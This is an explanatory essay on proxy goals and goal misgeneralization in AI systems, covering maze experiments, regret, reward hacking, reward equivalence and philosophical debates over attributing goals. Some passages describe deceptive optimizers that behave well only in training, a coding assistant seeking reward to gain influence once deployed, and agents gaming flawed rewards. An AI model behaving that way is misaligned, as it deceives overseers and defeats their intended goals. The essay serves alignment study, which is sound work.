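# AI systems whose proxy goal never departs from the intended goal in actual deployment

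## What does it mean for a proxy goal to match the intended goal throughout deployment?

In AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, a proxy goal is a goal that a system acquires in training in place of the one its designers intended. In the training situations, the proxy leads to the same actions as the intended goal, or nearly the same, so training does little or nothing to correct it. The proxy can match the intended goal throughout deployment if the two would lead to different actions only in situations that never arise. The system then always does what its designers wanted, though not for the reason they had in mind. Researchers mostly worry about the other case, in which the system meets a situation where the two goals lead to different actions and competently pursues the wrong one.

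### How training leaves the goal open

Engineers train a modern AI system by choosing a measure of success and using a learning algorithm to adjust the system's internal numbers until its outputs score well on that measure. In reinforcement learning, the measure is a reward that the system receives for the results of its actions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that the trained system may have an objective of its own by which it picks actions. Programmers specify the measure directly, but this objective is whatever the algorithm found that performed well in training.

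Training scores a system on its behaviour, so two systems that act alike in every training situation earn the same score, whatever goes on inside them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem in terms of two settings of a network's parameters that both do well on the training data but differ on later data. Which one training produces depends on the learning method's tendency to favour some solutions over others (its "inductive biases") and on chance, such as the random numbers the network started from. The paper calls a goal consistent with a system's behaviour in some setting if the behaviour there amounts to performing the task the goal describes well, and several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour. This definition doesn't require the system to have desires or to represent the goal internally.

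The rival goals need not be similar. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a simplified model of how a coding assistant learns, in which three quite different kinds of motivation can all get the highest score. The assistant might want reward itself. It might want a distant outcome, such as a great many paperclips, and seek high scores as a way to gain influence once deployed. Or it might have a collection of narrow habits that together happen to score perfectly. If the reward has flaws, the motivation that the developers intended may score worse than any of these.

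*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows the selection in a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. The researchers first trained the model on 1,500 sample answers until it responded to multiple-choice questions in one of two personas, with roughly equal probability. "Alice" answers correctly when the question is labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses when it is labelled "Distribution: B". "Bob" does the reverse. The questions are identical under both labels. After reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, with a reward for correct answers, the model responded as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A-labelled questions and fell from 40% to zero on B-labelled questions.

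The reward did not encourage refusals on B; they came with the policy that scored best on A. Barzdukas and colleagues built the two personas in by hand and say that natural failures may look quite different, so the experiment is evidence about what selection does once rival policies exist, not about how often ordinary training produces them. An operator who sent the model only A-labelled questions would have no complaint about refusals.

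### The mouse and the cheese

In the standard, simpler illustration, a simulated mouse starts somewhere in a maze and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. After enough practice, the mouse takes an efficient route to that corner. This behavior fits the designers' intended goal, "go to the cheese", and the proxy goal, "go to the corner", equally or almost equally well.

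This version of the example comes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). It is based on an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze, then placed it at random after training. The trained mouse ignored the cheese and ran to the upper right corner. They expect a learned proxy to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it relies on simpler features or because it supplies rewards more often. The corner may be the simpler feature here because its position is fixed, while the cheese could in principle be anywhere.

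A few training mazes with the cheese away from the corner may not correct a mouse that runs to the corner, because failing them barely lowers its average score. Suppose a perfect run scores 1, a failed run scores 0, and one training maze in a hundred has the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always runs to the corner then averages at most 0.01 below the best possible score. Real training stops short of the best possible score, and if it stops within 0.01 of it, it may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this result, and in their experiments with standard training, the mouse kept seeking the corner until around 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold varies by task. When the cheese was usually found with a dish instead of in a corner, separating the two in about 1% of mazes was enough to prevent the mistake.

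Actual networks do not always fit either label neatly. The mouse in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) was a network of 3.5 million parameters that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five block at the top right. In some mazes it passed the cheese and headed for the corner, and in others it went to the cheese. "Go to the corner" is therefore an idealization, but a useful one, because anyone can work out which moves serve that proxy goal in any maze.

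### Three claims about agreement

Deployment here means all the situations a system actually meets in use, as opposed to those it could meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, uses a related term, "deployment environment", for a system's use case together with the technical and institutional context in which it operates. The environment influences which situations arise but does not determine each one, and the same environment may produce a situation next year that it has never produced before.

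A divergent case is a situation in which an action that is best by the proxy goal is not best by the intended goal. For the corner-seeking mouse, that means most mazes with the cheese away from the corner, though not all: if the cheese lies on the mouse's way to the corner, the mouse gets it anyway. To say that the goals agree in a situation is to say that it is not a divergent case, so that whatever is best by the proxy is also best by the intended goal. Someone who reports that a proxy "matches" the intended goal could then mean any of three things:

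1. Agreement in training: the goals agree in the situations the system trained on, with at most rare exceptions.
2. Agreement in deployment: the goals agree in every situation the system really meets in use.
3. Agreement everywhere: the goals agree in every situation the system could possibly meet.

If two goals agree in every possible situation, they also agree in deployment. Agreement in training guarantees neither, as the scattered cheese example showed. Suppose a customer uses the corner-seeking mouse in a building where every maze has a cheese dispenser permanently bolted to its top-left corner. The mouse fetches the cheese every time, so the two goals agree in deployment. They do not agree everywhere, because the mouse would run past a dispenser in the middle of a maze. The systems at issue here are those with such a latent mismatch, a difference between the two goals that never shows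 up in deployment.

Whether a mismatch between the proxy goal and the intended goal is latent depends on the deployment environment as well as on the system. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to move around a grid, where it gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so shields were almost always worth having. In 200-step episodes, the monsters were often all gone after the early part, but the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An owner who ended every episode at step 25 would have had very little chance of discovering this, even though the agent's parameters would have been the same.

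The proxy and intended goals can agree throughout deployment even if deployment differs from training. A distribution shift is a change in which situations occur, or how often, between training or testing and deployment, and many such shifts are harmless. The mouse's new mazes can be larger and have unfamiliar wall patterns, but as long as it can find its way and the cheese stays in the corner, the same route satisfies both of its candidate goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues single out the dangerous kind of shift, in which situations that separate the goals are rare in training and common in deployment. A mismatch stays latent as long as no such situation arises in deployment, even if much else changes.

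### Robust alignment and pseudo-alignment

Hubinger and colleagues made the best-known attempt to classify these systems in 2019. They were writing about learned optimizers, which they called "mesa-optimizers". These are trained systems that search internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. They compared that internal objective with the training objective. The training objective can also differ from what the programmers want, but in the mouse's case the two coincide, because the mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese and that is what the programmers want.

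"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a learned optimizer robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective "across distributions". It calls the optimizer pseudo-aligned if the two objectives agree on past training data but not robustly across "possible future data", meaning data in testing, deployment or further training. The paper's example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may go to the doors, in which case it was robustly aligned, or to the red objects, in which case it was pseudo-aligned.

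Whether the mouse with the bolted dispensers is pseudo-aligned depends on what "possible future data" includes. If it includes any maze that could exist, the mouse is pseudo-aligned, because some of those mazes have the cheese elsewhere. If it includes only what testing, deployment and further training will actually contain, the mouse is not pseudo-aligned, because the objectives agree on all of it. The same paper's glossary does not settle the question. It defines a pseudo-aligned optimizer as one that appears aligned on the training data but is not robustly aligned. Robust alignment is alignment "across distributions", and the authors never list which distributions count. They add that for a pseudo-aligned optimizer "there will be environments" where the objectives diverge, which could mean either that such environments are possible or that the system will encounter one.

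The word "possible" supports the stricter reading, as does a later passage on deceptive optimizers, systems that behave well in training only as a means to some other end. Hubinger and colleagues write that preventing every distribution shift would merely patch the problem, and the underlying fault would still be the failure to align the system in the first place. But they grant that in the AI systems of the time, a small difference between training and deployment need not be a problem, provided it is small in the areas relevant to the task. They drew their distinction to warn about systems that go wrong outside the training distribution, and had little reason to classify a system that never meets a case where its objective would lead it astray. The 2019 terms are still in use and leave the status of such a system open.

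### Goal misgeneralization

Proxy goals are usually a concern because of goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations after training in which that goal matched the intended one. Langosco and colleagues say it occurs when an agent gets low reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward. Shah and colleagues add that the system must still have the capabilities needed for the intended goal, which distinguishes goal misgeneralization from an ordinary breakdown. One agent in their study had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that took the spheres in a wrong order, it showed goal misgeneralization by following the partner and accumulating negative reward. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it just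 got stuck, which was an ordinary breakdown. Goal misgeneralization also does not come from a faulty reward. If developers give a system a goal that is itself a poor stand-in for what they want, the failure is goal misspecification, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists separately.

Both technical definitions of goal misgeneralization require the failure to actually happen. The mouse among bolted dispensers never gets low reward and never acts against the intended goal, so it has not misgeneralized, although it could in another building. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* more loosely describes goal misgeneralisation as a model drawing "incorrect general lessons" from its training data. By that description, one could say that the mouse misgeneralized when it learned the wrong lesson in training, even if no maze ever tests that lesson. The technical definitions are more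 exact, and under them a latent mismatch is at most a precondition for goal misgeneralization.

The mouse has an unintended goal, but it behaves as intended in every maze it enters. Is it aligned? Does the mismatch between the two goals matter if it never affects the mouse's behavior? Could anyone have known before deployment that it never would?

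## When can two different goals recommend the same actions everywhere a system goes?

Two different goals can recommend the same actions everywhere a system goes for either of two reasons. They may express the same incentives in different forms, just as a price can be written in dollars or cents. Or they may differ only in situations the system never enters, as with the mouse in the building of bolted cheese dispensers. Reinforcement learning theory distinguishes these two cases and includes a way to measure how much is lost when the agreement is imperfect.

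In that theory, a goal is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step a system takes. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects over a run, averaged over chance events, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the intended goal gives the mouse a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, the proxy gives it 1 for first reaching the top-left corner, and each step of delay shrinks the reward by 1%. A reward on the eleventh step is then worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. Because delay shrinks the reward, the mouse does best under either goal by taking a shortest route.

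### The containment condition

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state the condition for agreement one maze at a time. They call a maze "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the intended goal. Writing Best(goal, maze) for the set of policies with the highest return, the condition is:

Best(proxy, maze) ⊆ Best(intended, maze)

A maze where this fails is a divergent case.

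Every policy that is optimal for the proxy must also be optimal for the intended goal, but the reverse isn't required, because the system follows the proxy. Suppose the designers want the cheese but don't care how long the mouse takes, while the proxy rewards speed. The intended goal then has many optimal policies, some of them very slow, and the proxy has only a few, all of which fetch the cheese. The proxy is stricter than necessary, but this does no harm. If instead the designers want the cheese quickly and the proxy doesn't reward speed, some policies that are optimal for the proxy are too slow for the intended goal, so the condition fails.

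Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use a stricter condition. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have exactly the same set of optimal policies under every distribution of situations available for training. The example of the patient designers and the hurried mouse fails this test, even though the mouse's behaviour satisfies the designers. This two-way condition is useful for determining whether optimal behaviour could ever distinguish the goals, but the one-way condition is enough for determining whether the proxy does any harm.

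When several policies tie for best by the proxy, the proxy does not determine which one the system follows, so the condition requires all of them to be acceptable. If a wall surrounds the top-left corner of the maze but the mouse can still reach the cheese, every policy scores zero by the proxy. Every policy is then optimal by the proxy, including one that runs away from the cheese, so the maze is divergent. If the wall instead surrounds the cheese, somewhere away from the corner, every policy scores zero by the intended goal. All of the mouse's options are then equally good, so the maze is not divergent, even though the corner is empty.

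Cheese on the way to the corner is usually harmless, but if two routes are equally short and only one has cheese, the proxy ranks them equally and the maze is divergent. This assumes that the run continues after the mouse takes the cheese. In the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the run ended at that point, so the mouse could not reach the corner if the cheese was in the only corridor leading to it. Every policy then scored zero on the proxy, and the maze counted as divergent.

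A real system may happen to break ties in favour of the intended goal, perhaps because of tendencies left over from training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore describe such mazes as only "possibly" distinguishing. Containment is sufficient but not necessary for good behaviour from a system that pursues its proxy optimally.

### Regret

When the condition fails, regret measures how much that costs. The regret of a policy in a maze is the best return that any policy could get there by the intended goal, minus the return that this policy gets:

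Regret(policy, maze) = best possible return − return of the policy

Over a distribution of mazes, the expected regret is the average, with each maze weighted by how often it occurs. Suppose the corner is eleven steps from the start and usually holds the cheese, but in one maze in 1,000 the cheese lies in a side passage six steps away. A mouse that runs to the corner and stays there has these results:

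| Maze | Best possible return | Return of the corner-seeking mouse | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0 |
| Cheese in the side passage | 0.951 | 0 | 0.951 |
| Average, with one side passage in 1,000 | 0.9044 | 0.9035 | 0.00095 |

If the cheese is always in the corner, the regret is exactly zero. With the rare side passage, the average regret is about a tenth of one percent, although in any single run the mouse loses either nothing or everything. If each maze is an independent draw, a mouse that runs 100 mazes has about a 90% chance of never meeting the side passage, and a mouse that runs 1,000 has about a 37% chance. Two identical mice in identical buildings could therefore have different records over their working lives, with the mismatch staying latent in one and showing up in the other. The average regret also depends on the size of the loss. If a missed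 cheese meant a loss of 1,000 for the owner instead of about 1, the same rare maze would raise the average regret to about 1, which is more than the mouse earns in an ordinary run.

A system with the right goal can still incur regret. Suppose the mouse cannot see the cheese until it is next to it. A mouse that seeks cheese should still try the corner first, because the cheese is almost always there. In the rare maze where the cheese is in the side passage, the mouse finds the corner empty, retraces its eleven steps, walks six more to the side passage and takes the cheese on the 28th step, for a return of 0.762. Its regret is 0.19 relative to a policy given the cheese's location. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat this kind of loss separately, because no policy with the same information as the mouse could avoid it entirely. The corner-seeking mouse loses much more because it stops at the empty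 corner.

Approximate agreement needs a tolerance, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call C. A maze is divergent at tolerance C if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return under the intended goal. Suppose two equally short routes lead to cheese in the corner, and the designers would deduct 0.01 if the mouse brushed against wet paint on one of them. The proxy ignores paint, so a policy that is optimal for it may take the painted route, and the strict condition fails. Such a policy loses at most 0.01, so at a tolerance of 0.05 the maze is neither strictly harmless nor divergent.

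### Systems that fall short of their own goal

Containment compares only optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies a condition that also covers non-optimal policies. It calls two reward functions "unhackable" if no change of policy raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. The paper is about rewards that developers specify, but the mathematics applies equally to a goal that a system learns in training.

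Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Suppose the intended goal values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, while the proxy values each at 1. Both goals recommend cleaning all three rooms, so containment holds. But the proxy gives 2 for the attic and bedroom together and 1 for the kitchen, while the intended goal gives 2.5 and 3. A half-trained robot that switched from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the other two rooms would score higher on the proxy but lower on the intended goal.

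Neither condition implies the other. Suppose all three rooms are worth 1 under the intended goal and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. The pair is unhackable, but a robot that cleans only the attic and bedroom is optimal under the proxy and not under the intended goal.

Two goals that really differ can almost never be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies including those that act partly at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them rates all policies alike. The simplest version of the proof uses a weighted coin, flipped at the start of a run, to choose between a policy that is best by both goals and one that is worst by both. For any third policy, some weighting of the coin matches that policy's return by the proxy, and some weighting matches its return by the intended goal. If those weightings differed,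 a coin weighted halfway between them would beat the third policy by one goal and lose to it by the other, which unhackability forbids. The weightings are therefore always the same, so the two goals rank all policies in the same order.

The result still holds for only the policies that score close to the best on the proxy. It fails for a finite list of policies, where unhackable pairs of differing goals always exist. A proxy that ranks policies differently from the intended goal therefore cannot be safe against every possible imperfection in the robot's training, but it can sometimes be safe if the designer knows which few policies the robot might end up with. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", since a hackable pair need not lead to any hacking.

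### Goals that agree in every environment

Some pairs of reward functions always recommend the same actions because they differ only in how they are written. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, however those states are connected. For rewards attached to states, they showed that this happens exactly when one function is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

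When rewards attach to the steps between states, a further change is harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can assign any number Φ, called a potential, to each state and pay a bonus for moving between states that depends on the difference. With a discount factor γ (0.99 for the mouse), the bonus for a step from state s to state s′ is:

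γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long run, the potential added when the system enters a state cancels against the potential subtracted when it leaves. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and this is the same whatever the system does, so the bonus doesn't change how the policies rank. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that such a bonus is formally a gradient, like the slope of a hill, where a walker who returns to the start has gained no height.

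Bonuses without this structure can change what is optimal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates this with a bicycle that loses 1 for every step and earns 100 at its destination. Suppose we add a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, to guide the bicycle. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain 1 by taking both, and can repeat this forever without arriving. If the bonus came from a potential, the step back would also lose the 3, and the two steps would total −2, as they did without the bonus. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal and did not penalize it for driving away. It drove in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

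Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the reward can make a bad policy optimal, unless one assumes something further about the environment. The reward for reaching the corner is not a rescaled or reshaped version of the reward for reaching the cheese, so the agreement between the mouse's two goals depends on such an assumption, namely that the cheese is in the corner. Amin and Singh would say that dollars and cents are the same goal, but that the corner and the cheese are different goals.

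### Goals that agree only where the system goes

This second kind of agreement is an obstacle for researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x in a grid with walls. The agent may value only x, or it may also place a lower value on another square, y, and pass through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. In that grid, observers can't tell which is true, however long they watch. When the experimenters move the walls, the agent's behaviour shows that it values y. In one layout it goes to y because y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven.

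Amin and Singh call this ambiguity "experimental" because the right experiments remove it. An experimenter with full control of the environment can first find the best and worst states by having the agent choose between states directly. In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. From the odds at which the agent switches, the experimenter can work out how much the state is worth to it. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required. By contrast, in simulated 10-by-10 mazes where the highest reward was 10, the best method they tried that saw only one maze had a worst error on any square that averaged more than 5.

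The same ambiguity arises outside mazes. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a system learns to judge whether code is correct using an engineer's labels, which are always right. It may learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict the engineer's label. These goals lead to different answers only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice, so a company that never receives such code will see no difference. Friedl and colleagues prove that in such a case, training may produce a system with the wrong goal if it treats all equally capable systems alike, even when that goal leads to bad policies only in circumstances that never arise in deployment.

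Whether two goals agree can also depend on how likely each outcome of an action is. Suppose a lever opens one of two hatches with equal probability. One reward function gives 0 for either hatch, and another gives 10 for the left and −10 for the right. A pull averages 0 under both functions, so they recommend the same use of the lever. If wear makes the left hatch open 90% of the time, a pull averages 8 under the second function and still 0 under the first. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general form of this. When an action's outcome probabilities change, reward functions that were equivalent under the old probabilities can give that action any average value under the new ones. The proof relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads, as the hatch rewards do.

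Two goals can differ only in states the system never visits and still recommend different actions. The mouse that sits in an empty corner has a regret of 0.951 because it never visits the square with the cheese. The same paper by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues gives the exact condition for optimal behaviour to leave a reward function undetermined. In states that an optimal policy could reach but doesn't, the reward can take almost any value, provided that it never makes leaving the policy's usual path worthwhile. For a proxy to be harmless, neither the proxy nor the intended goal can make leaving that path worthwhile.

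### A door the mouse can open

Suppose a door beside the mouse's starting point leads to an annex with its own top-left corner, which is empty and five steps away. The cheese is still in the top-left corner of the main room, eleven steps away. The door locks behind the mouse, so it can reach only one of the two corners in a run. None of the training mazes had a door, so training did not determine the reward r that the proxy gives for reaching the annex's corner.

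Under the proxy, going through the door earns r × 0.99⁴, or about 0.961r, and staying in the main room earns 0.904. The mouse therefore leaves the door shut as long as r is below about 0.94, whether r is 0.5, 0 or −1,000. With any of these proxies, it gets the cheese every time. But if training produced the proxy "reach any top-left corner, the sooner the better", then r is 1, and the mouse goes through the door and never gets the cheese, for a regret of 0.904. The building and the training record are the same in each case, so whether the mouse ever enters the room where the goals disagree depends partly on the proxy.

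The distances matter too. With r at 0.5, the mouse ignores the annex when the cheese is 11 steps away. But if new walls made that route 80 steps long, under the proxy the cheese corner would be worth 0.45 and the annex 0.48, so the mouse would go through the door to the annex.

The visit count of a state and action is the expected number of times a policy takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the visit count. Visit counts depend on both the policy and the environment, so a list of the situations in deployment is incomplete unless it specifies which policy the system will follow there. For a system that pursues a proxy, the proxy largely determines that policy.

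Two goals can diverge after a delay. Suppose the door is stuck, and the mouse can loosen it in passing on Monday, at no loss of time, so that it opens on Tuesday. Under the intended goal, loosening the door does no harm, because a mouse that wanted cheese would ignore the annex. Under the proxy with r equal to 1, loosening it is useful, because Tuesday's corner will be closer. On Monday the mouse loosens the door and still fetches the cheese on the eleventh step, with zero regret. On Tuesday it runs into the annex. The goals don't diverge on Monday alone, but they do over the two days together, so whether they count as recommending the same actions depends on how long a period counts as one situation. A mouse whose proxy covered only the current day's reward would have no reason to touch the door.

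For the same reason, a statistical match between two goals under one policy is weak evidence of a match under another. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes how a reward can track the real objective well while a system follows its original policy, and how optimizing that reward can break the correlation and make performance on the real objective worse than before. Skalse, Howe and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues trained agents on hand-built proxy rewards in nine settings, and that optimization brought the proxy into conflict with the true reward in five of them.

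## If behaviour never differs, is there a fact about which goal the system has?

The mouse in the building with bolted dispensers supposedly has the goal of reaching the corner, not the cheese. But in that building it always reaches both at the same moment, so its behaviour there fits either goal equally well. Perhaps there is no fact about which goal it has, and therefore no latent mismatch. That depends on what makes it true that something has a goal, and philosophers have debated closely related questions for decades.

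### Goals as interpretations

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people attribute beliefs and goals by taking an "intentional stance". They treat a thing as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever serves its goals, given its beliefs. This is useful when the thing is too complicated to predict from its physics or design. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed cold weather makes food scarce. The description is useful whether or not anything in the bear's head corresponds to it.

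Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that if a goal is just part of a good explanation, then several equally valid explanations can coexist, each predicting well in its own context. They discuss a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, in which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimizing for that goal. Where the dispensers are bolted down, "corner" and "cheese" predict the same moves, so the mouse would get the same score for both. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores describe how well somebody's model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

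A blunter version holds that if a behaviour never occurs in the situations a model covers, it isn't in the model. How the mouse would act if the cheese were in the middle of the maze then concerns some other use of the network, and has no bearing on the mouse that fetches cheese from dispensers.

Dennett's stance doesn't support the blunt version. Bellot and his co-authors point out that the description of the bear is useful because it helps people anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes, in conditions nobody has yet observed. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) likewise discusses "interpretationism", the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well, and includes counterfactual behaviour in what needs explaining. For instance, when a language model coins a name, the right account of what it intends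 the name to mean should also cover how it would answer further questions about it. By this standard, "corner" is a better interpretation of the mouse than "cheese", because it also correctly predicts what the mouse does in mazes with scattered cheese.

A mathematical argument for scepticism goes further, because it applies even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function R, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into a policy π:

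p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. For any reward function whatever, some planner yields the observed policy. At least three odd pairs always fit:

- The mouse wants nothing, and its planner produces these moves regardless of the reward.
- The mouse wants, on each square, to make exactly the move it makes, and its planner picks the most rewarding move.
- The mouse wants to avoid each of those moves, and its planner picks the least rewarding one.

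Amin and Singh assumed that the agent plans optimally, so more experiments would remove the ambiguity they studied. Neither experiments nor a preference for simple explanations can remove the ambiguity between pairs of goal and planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The three odd pairs are barely more complex than the policy, so they are among the simplest explanations available. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds little length, so "wants cheese and plans well" and "hates cheese and plans as badly as possible" have descriptions of nearly equal length. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which has no agreed definition, but the result doesn't seem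 to depend on choosing one odd language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers preferences must add assumptions that can't come from observation.

This helps the sceptic about latent mismatches less than it seems to. If it removes the difference between the two goals among the dispensers, it also removes it in a maze where the mouse runs straight past the cheese to an empty corner, which hardly anyone would accept. The ordinary assumption that the mouse is a decent planner restores the difference in both places, because a decent planner that wanted the cheese and could see it would not run past it. Claims about goals do depend on an assumption about competence, but that assumption is no less reasonable for mazes the mouse never enters.

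Inferring a system's goals from its behaviour is less reliable for some systems than for others. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that with animals, one can start from basic goals such as feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating, and use them to infer the animal's beliefs. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain.

### Plus and quus

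The best-known puzzle of this shape comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

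All her past answers fit both functions. The sceptic grants her perfect access to every fact about her past mind and behaviour, and asks which of them makes it true that she meant plus. If she can't name one even then, the sceptic concludes that there is no such fact. Kripke called the suggestion about quus "crazy" but not logically impossible, so if it is false, some fact ought to refute it.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the argument to language models, where correct use of an expression near the training data does not by itself justify expecting the same meaning far from it. In the mouse example, the cheese corresponds to plus and the corner to quus. David Lewis replied to Kripke that adding is more natural than "quadding", which treats large numbers as a special case, and is therefore a better candidate for what the person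 meant. That reply doesn't help the mouse's designers, because a fixed corner is at least as natural a target as a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues even expected systems to learn proxies rather than intended goals partly because proxies are simpler.

The most obvious reply is that she meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125 if anyone had asked. A matching account of desire holds that to desire something is to have suitable dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes this account as so popular that one of its opponents calls it the standard theory. On this account, the mouse in the bolted building has the corner goal because of what it would do elsewhere.

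Kripke's three objections to dispositions do not apply equally well to AI systems. One is that people are finite. Some numbers are too large for anyone to add, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it will never get there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add enormous numbers. The mouse is like the glass in this respect. A maze with the cheese in the middle is no larger than any other, and the network can run in it without changing a single parameter. The network therefore already has the disposition to run past the cheese, even if nobody ever builds the maze.

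Another objection is that meaning concerns how a person ought to answer, not just how she will. This has little force here, because the mouse can have a goal without being justified in running to the corner.

The objection about error is harder to answer. Someone who regularly forgets to carry could be adding badly or computing a different function correctly. Similarly, a mouse that runs past the cheese to the corner might want the corner, or might want the cheese and be making a mistake. Considering more of the mouse's dispositions helps to distinguish these cases. If it wanted cheese and mistakenly expected it in the corner, it would leave on finding the corner empty, but if it wanted the corner, it would stay. Such tests rule out some explanations based on error, but never all of them, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

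A system can have a disposition that an observer can't work out from its past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues show this for a medical system whose goal is known. The system has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients whose blood pressure varies naturally, and must now treat patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. Two models of the underlying causes fit everything it has seen. Under one, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The system will follow whichever model it has internalized, but an observer can't tell which one from its past choices.

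Dispositions are also a good basis for attributing goals only if trained systems behave coherently in unfamiliar situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 maze agents. They trained each agent to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on a second object. Next they put two objects in each maze, in 276 combinations, and recorded which one the agent reached first over 100 runs. If an agent has coherent preferences, one score per object should be enough to predict its choices. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the favoured object in the rest about 90% of the time, although training had never rewarded any particular choice between two objects.

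Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Two agents whose training ended on the same object could therefore rank other objects differently, and an owner who only ever put that object in the maze couldn't tell. Brown and Young defined a preference as what the agent tends to choose, so someone who denies that choices reveal goals won't be persuaded by their result. It does show that behaviour outside training can be orderly enough to describe in terms of goals, at least in small mazes.

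### The frog and the fly

A frog darts its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Suppose that every fly in its habitat fits this description and nothing else there does. Is the brain state that triggers the tongue about flies, about food, or about small dark moving things? Philosophers have used this case for decades to test theories on which a mental state's content depends on its function, and its function on what natural selection favoured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reviews the debate. The answer affects what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet makes a mistake if the state is about flies, but not if it is about small dark moving things.

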